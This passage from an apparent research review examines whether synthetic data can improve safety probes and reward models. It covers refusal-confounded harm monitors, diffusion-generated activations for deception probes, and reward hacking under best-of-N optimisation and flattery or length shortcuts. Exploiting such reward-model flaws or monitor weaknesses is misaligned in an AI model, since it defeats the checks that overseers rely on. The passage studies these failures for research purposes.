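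Latent Guard compares a request's activations with the average activations for two groups of training requests. In the basic recipe, one group holds 100 harmful requests that the model refused and the other holds 100 harmless requests that it answered, so harm and refusal are perfectly correlated. To weaken this correlation, a variant draws the harmful group from a pool that also includes harmful requests the model answered. But safety-trained models answer almost none of the requests in that pool, so for 14 of the 15 models, at least 95% of the harmful group still consisted of refused requests.

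If the harmful group contained 95 refused requests and five answered ones, a monitor that detected only refusal would be right on 195 of the 200 training examples. Little in the data would push it to learn about harm instead. Ibrahim and colleagues' chest X-rays had the same problem when every man was healthy and every woman was ill.

To find out what the monitor had learned, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at requests that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_A$ be the AUROC with which A's monitor picks out the requests that A refused, and $\pi_B$ the same for B. They computed

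$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1.$$

If the two monitors scored the requests identically, one would succeed wherever the other failed, so a $\pi_A$ of 0.7 would mean a $\pi_B$ of 0.3 and a $\Pi$ of 0. If each monitor followed its own model's decisions, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ could both be high and $\Pi$ would be positive. For comparison, the probability that a model's reply begins with a refusal had a $\Pi$ of 0.45.

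The result depended on where the monitor read activations. At the end of the user's request, $\Pi$ was only 0.04, so the monitor was largely independent of the refusal decision, but it was a poor detector. On reworded requests, with the threshold set to match the false-alarm rate of the models' own refusals, it caught 23% of harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. When it read activations just before the reply, it caught 44%, but $\Pi$ rose to 0.23, and its output mostly duplicated the refusal decision it was supposed to check.

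Part of its apparent advantage also arose because the researchers identified refusals by searching replies for standard phrases. Mishra and colleagues audited 135 replies that this method had counted as answers to harmful requests, and only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals in different words.

Choosing training examples without regard to refusal weakened the link but didn't produce a better monitor. With 100 examples per class, a linear probe applied just before the reply typically caught 8.2 percentage points more harmful requests than the model's refusals did. With 2,000 per class, the probe's $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12, and it caught 2.5 points fewer than the refusals. A probe applied at the end of the request and trained on the same 2,000 examples per class caught about as many as the refusals, as did an ordinary classifier that used only text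 embeddings.

Synthetic data could in principle supply the missing combinations. Harmless requests that sound alarming are fairly easy to write, and the larger training sets included many of them. The probes learned to ignore alarming words, but at a threshold suited to these alarming-sounding requests, one probe flagged 59% of harmless requests of another kind, while the models refused only 4%. The other missing combination, harmful requests that a model answers, is harder to supply because a well-trained model seldom answers such requests.

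### Generating activations directly

A probe takes activations as input, so a generator could produce activations directly instead of text, much as LENS produces embeddings for a reward model. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a suitable kind of generator by training diffusion models on one billion activations that Llama models produced while processing ordinary web text.

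Each training step mixes a real activation $z_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network learns to predict $\varepsilon - z_0$, the direction from the real activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, the procedure starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and takes small steps in the opposite direction.

Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets differ in average and spread. For a Llama model with about one billion parameters, the best generator's activations were 0.53 from the real ones, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the distances were 5.93 and 2.60. The generated activations were therefore close to real ones on the whole, but the distance would barely change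 if a rare kind of activation were missing.

The diffusion model had two other uses. Strong steering can push activations into regions that the language model never normally reaches, which garbles its text. Adding noise to a steered activation and then removing the noise with the diffusion model made the text more fluent for the same strength of behaviour. The diffusion model's internal units were also useful as features for classification. Across 113 tasks, the best single unit gave a mean AUROC of 0.87 for the larger Llama model, compared with 0.82 for the best single neuron in Llama itself.

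Luo and colleagues did not train probes on the generated activations, and nobody else appears to have published such an experiment as of December 2026. The existing generator would need adapting for this because it takes no label, so a developer can't request an activation typical of deception. It also produces the activation for one token at a time, while many probes combine activations from a whole response. Virtual outlier synthesis needs no labelled examples of unsafe behaviour because it treats unlikely points as unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar activation isn't necessarily a sign of misconduct.

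A developer could instead take the activation from a confirmed case of deception, add noise and let the diffusion model turn it into a realistic variant. The model's training would help, because a billion ordinary activations contain far more information about how activations vary than three positives do. But that training could also lead the model to remove whatever made the deceptive activation unusual, leaving a normal activation with the wrong label. A test would have to check the labels on real held-out cases and compare the variants with plain copies and simple noise.

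## Which differences between image labels and preference labels limit the analogy?

An image label such as "cat" describes a single photograph and usually remains correct if the photograph is slightly altered. A preference label records how somebody ranked two responses. Developers train a model on these labels, then search for responses that it scores highly. Small errors in synthetic data can therefore matter more for preferences than for images, although preference data also have advantages.

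### Noise can reverse a close comparison

Suppose a perfect reward model would score the preferred response 1.3 and the rejected one 1.0. If latent noise lowers the first score by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, the scores become 1.1 and 1.2. The margin falls from 0.3 to −0.1, so the synthetic pair now has the wrong label, although neither response changed much.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) states the general rule behind the LENS guarantee, which is that a pair keeps its order if the error in its margin is smaller than the margin. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each score reverses 24% of pairs with a margin of 0.3, but only 0.9% of pairs with a margin of 1.

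An image near the boundary between two classes has the same problem, but near-ties are more typical of preference data. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe the task as choosing between two imperfect answers that often differ only subtly. The original label is also least reliable on these pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better response only 57% of the time when the margin is 0.3. If noise then reverses the labels on 24% of such pairs, the inherited label is right only 54% of the time.

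Reward models can tolerate a lot of random label noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, simulated annotators who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. These annotators picked the worse response in 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons, yet the reward models still improved with more data in much the same way as those trained on perfect labels. These mistakes partly averaged out because they were independent, but eight noisy versions of one mislabelled pair all repeat the same mistake.

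A weak preference can still be reliable. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a public data set in which annotators also rate how strongly they prefer a response. When the other annotators' preferences were weakest, a held-out annotator still favoured the same response 96.35% of the time, compared with 100% when they were strongest.

Recording the strength of each preference could help with augmentation, because practitioners could then add less noise to pairs with weak preferences or leave them out. It may also improve the reward model directly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that models trained on graded preferences were less confident on ambiguous pairs and made far fewer confident mistakes.

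### One person's choice, multiplied

When two people disagree about which of two answers is better, there may be no fact that would show who is right. Doctors also disagree about scans, but a biopsy can often settle the question.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured this disagreement in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. Even on the 2,885 pairs where judges agreed within each group, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, and on another 14.4% one group chose a winner while the other saw a tie.

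Leaving out close comparisons might not remove much of the disagreement between experts and crowdworkers. Jha sorted the pairs by the difference in overall quality between the two language models that wrote the responses. The two groups' majority labels differed on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51.4% of pairs from the most unequal ones. But a model's overall quality is only a rough guide to the quality of a single response.

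Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers. The correct Bradley–Terry margin is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Eight people would all agree less than 2% of the time, but adding seven perturbed versions of one person's choice always produces eight pairs with the same label. A reward model that fits these pairs closely will learn a margin well above 0.41, or well below −0.41 if that person was in the minority.

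The problem is milder across a large data set. If 1,000 annotators each judge one similar pair and the practitioner expands every pair into eight, about 60% of the labels will still favour the shorter answer. The augmented data will make the result look more certain than it is, but they won't shift it. That share can change if a method expands some pairs more than others, as MARS does, or if only a few people supplied the labels.

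Disagreements between annotators also average out in some uses of the data but not in others. Jha found that expert and crowd labels ranked the six language models in MultiPref identically. With 20 models spread over the same range, he estimates a 99.97% chance that at least one would change rank. A reward model learns from the individual labels, so Jha expects it to inherit the disagreement, although he tested this only for language models used as judges. All three judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Using language models to label data may therefore also multiply one group's opinions.

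A generator could in principle produce separate examples for each group of annotators, as some medical generators do for groups of patients. That requires data that record who gave each label. Jha considered four data sets and had to reject two, one because no two people had judged the same item and the other because it was released with only combined scores.

### Optimisation finds the errors

A reward model that misjudges 1% of responses can do much more damage than a classifier that mislabels 1% of photographs. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates one response in every 100, perhaps because of a flattering phrase. In a test on random pairs, the flaw affects only about 2% of comparisons. But if a developer generates 16 responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, about 15% of prompts will have at least one overrated response, and the developer will probably keep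 it. With 1,000 responses per prompt, almost every prompt will have at least one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023 with a gold reward model. As Aouad and colleagues describe the result, the gold score at first rises in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$ and later falls, even though the trained reward model's own score keeps improving. Here $K$ is the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original one, a measure of how far optimisation has gone. For best-of-$N$ selection, the usual formula is

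$$K = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which gives 1.8 for 16 responses, the number used to test LENS, and 8.0 for 8,192.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an extreme example from legal reasoning, using a reward designed to favour surface features such as citations and legal jargon. During training, this reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work showing that methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way when optimised too far.

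Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, each response has an independent quality drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that with $M$ comparisons, the average improvement over the original language model is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

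This limit applies however the developer uses the comparisons, so synthetic pairs made from them can't raise it. Even real comparisons raise it slowly. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 real comparisons increases the part of the limit that depends on data by 13% if $p = 1$ and by 29% if $p = 0.01$. The proof treats the quality of every response as independent, which leaves out one possible source of improvement. Embeddings can show that two responses are similar, and so probably similar in quality.

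In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from these labels. The highest gold score each reward model could achieve grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ often fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

The theory suggests letting $K$ grow with $\log(pM)$, so a developer who counted synthetic pairs as real ones would optimise too far. Enlarging the data eightfold would seem to justify increasing $K$ by $\log 8 \approx 2.1$, more than the total $K$ of best-of-16 selection.

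### Length, style and flattery

Reward models tend to score long and flattering answers higher. Length and style resemble the grass behind a cow in a photo, but they are harder to separate from what people care about. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, and some annotators may really prefer a flattering one.

Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models to tell preferred from rejected responses in HH-RLHF, and none reached an AUROC of 0.74 from the text alone. They then added four simple features as inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. This raised AUROC to as much as 0.84. Some of the improvement may reflect real quality and some may reflect shortcuts, but AUROC doesn't measure how much comes from each.

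Nothing in the training of a VAE on embeddings specifically removes such features. The reconstruction loss favors preserving whatever varies most between responses, which probably includes length and tone. LENS also trains its VAE to separate preferred from rejected responses, and a shortcut that predicts the label would help with that.

Another kind of augmentation tries to break these links. RRM, a 2024 method, takes two responses written for other prompts, attaches them to the current prompt and labels the pair a tie. Neither response answers the prompt, so a reward model that prefers one of them must be relying on something else, such as style. The method doesn't require a generator or anyone to identify the shortcut in advance.

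Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, compared RRM with a method of their own. They reasoned that if a response really addresses its prompt, it should be possible to work out the prompt from the response. They trained a decoder to predict the prompt's embedding $x$ from a simplified representation $u$ of the response, and used the error

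$$s = \|Lu + b - x\|^2$$

as a measure of how far the response strays from the prompt, where $L$ and $b$ are learned. During reward-model training, they gave more weight to pairs in which the preferred response was also the more relevant one. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model, with nine billion parameters, ranked correctly on the benchmark RewardBench.

| Method | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
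|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| RRM | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 |

Both methods improved the overall score but made the model worse at ranking responses to safety prompts. Lu and colleagues explain that a refusal can look irrelevant because it avoids doing what the prompt asks. RRM may have a related problem, because a standard refusal taken from another prompt can be the right answer to a harmful request. The original version of RRM might do better, since Lu and colleagues had to adapt it to Bradley–Terry training, which has no ties. They also report results for their own method at its best setting.

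The decoder experiment bears more directly on augmentation, and suggests that varying the responses to each prompt helps more than adding prompts. Lu and colleagues tested whether the decoder matched a prompt better to an original response than to a rewritten version that was longer or more flattering. It did so in 79.3% of 300 cases when trained on 20,000 prompts with one response each, and in 83.3% when trained on 80,000 prompts. Training on the original 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from other language models, raised the figure to 87.7%. The two larger training sets contained the same number of responses, but the difference between their results is only 13 test cases.

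This is likely because four independently written answers share the prompt's subject but differ in style, so the decoder learns to ignore style. Small perturbations of a single answer would probably keep its style, so LENS would miss this benefit.

Rewriting text can also separate a shortcut, such as length, from quality. A language model can lengthen an answer without changing its claims, which is easier than removing a scanner's marks from an X-ray without disturbing the signs of disease. But Pukdee and colleagues warn that training on pairs in which one response is an edited version of the other can conflict with the Bradley–Terry model. The model is guaranteed to fit when the preferred and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. In a simulation where no Bradley–Terry model could fit, the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points after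 about 131,000 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when the model did fit.

### Turning embeddings back into text

Radiologists could judge synthetic liver lesions by eye, but nobody can read a synthetic embedding directly. *inversedMixup* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns such embeddings into text. It interpolates between the embeddings of two sentences, which may belong to different classes, and blends their labels in the same proportions. A small adaptor network then converts the mixed embedding into a form that a language model accepts in place of a word, and the language model writes the corresponding sentence. Kong and colleagues first train the adaptor to reconstruct ordinary sentences, then adjust it on examples from the task.

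Many of the sentences had wrong labels. In one case, the method mixed a question about where a battle took place with one about the name for a newborn kangaroo, and produced a question about the name of a four-legged North American animal. The label should have been "entity", but blending made it half "entity" and half "location". Mixing a question about the Milky Way with one about the year Mercury was discovered produced a question about the name of a planet, and the correct label for that question matched neither of the originals.

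Once the sentences were readable, a language model could relabel them, and this worked better than blended labels at every mixing ratio tested. With one real example per class, the full method raised accuracy on a set of questions from 36.8% to 41.6%, compared with 37.7% for ordinary mixing. With the full training set, accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.5%. Some of the gain probably comes from the language model's knowledge, which it adds when it writes the sentences and when it labels them.

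Kong and colleagues tested the method on classifying topics and questions, not on preferences. A long response has many details that may be hard to recover from a single vector, and losing even a few could remove whatever made it better than the other response. The language model may also write a fluent sentence from an unrealistic embedding, which would hide the flaw from a reader checking for it. Decoding every embedding would also lose much of the time that LENS saves. Decoding a sample of pairs and asking people to compare them would take less time and supplement the check that Tao and colleagues made with another reward model.

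### Comparisons that reach the test data

An image classifier needs examples of each kind of object it will classify. A reward model also needs comparisons that link the kinds of response it will rank. If every training pair compares a harmful answer with a harmless one, the data provide little evidence about which of two harmless recipes is better.

Pukdee and colleagues call this property connectivity and define it as

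$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f, g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test}}(f - g)},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions that the model could learn, and $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ are their margins on a training pair. The denominator measures how differently they score responses to the same test prompt. If connectivity is low, two reward functions can give almost the same margins in training and still disagree widely on the test data. More connectivity reduces the guaranteed limit on the error, while larger margins make the remaining error less likely to reverse a pair.

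To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets. They tested all of them on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, with labels from a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
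| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but did better than the two safety-focused sets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which had much lower connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margins and fairly high connectivity. Four data sets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of their other differences, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having lower connectivity.

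Perturbing an embedding produces a response close to the original, so it probably does little to link distant kinds of response. Pairing responses across prompts could create such links, but nobody has judged those pairs. In Pukdee and colleagues' simulations, choosing better-connected comparisons did not help when the margins were too small.

### What favours alignment data

The main advantage is that pretrained language models already supply good embeddings. In Tao and colleagues' tests with 1,000 real HH-RLHF pairs and no augmentation, a small network on fixed embeddings scored only 0.02 to 0.06 lower in gold reward than a fully fine-tuned language model, across all six language models tested. On TL;DR, the small network scored higher.

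A generator for such embeddings therefore only has to learn how meaningful vectors vary, not what text means. The reward model also uses the vectors directly, which avoids the loss of detail that spoiled DeVries and Taylor's decoded images. But a baseline trained only on real data uses the same embeddings, so their quality isn't evidence that a generator helps. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with BERT embeddings, a VAE did no better than simply copying real examples.

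Developers can also create the situations they want people to judge, whereas a hospital can't obtain more cases of a rare disease on demand. A developer can write a new prompt, generate several different answers and ask someone to compare them. Developers can also choose comparisons that fill a known gap, and ask several people about the same pair when opinions are likely to differ. Creating useful comparisons is harder for unsafe behaviour that a model seldom shows.
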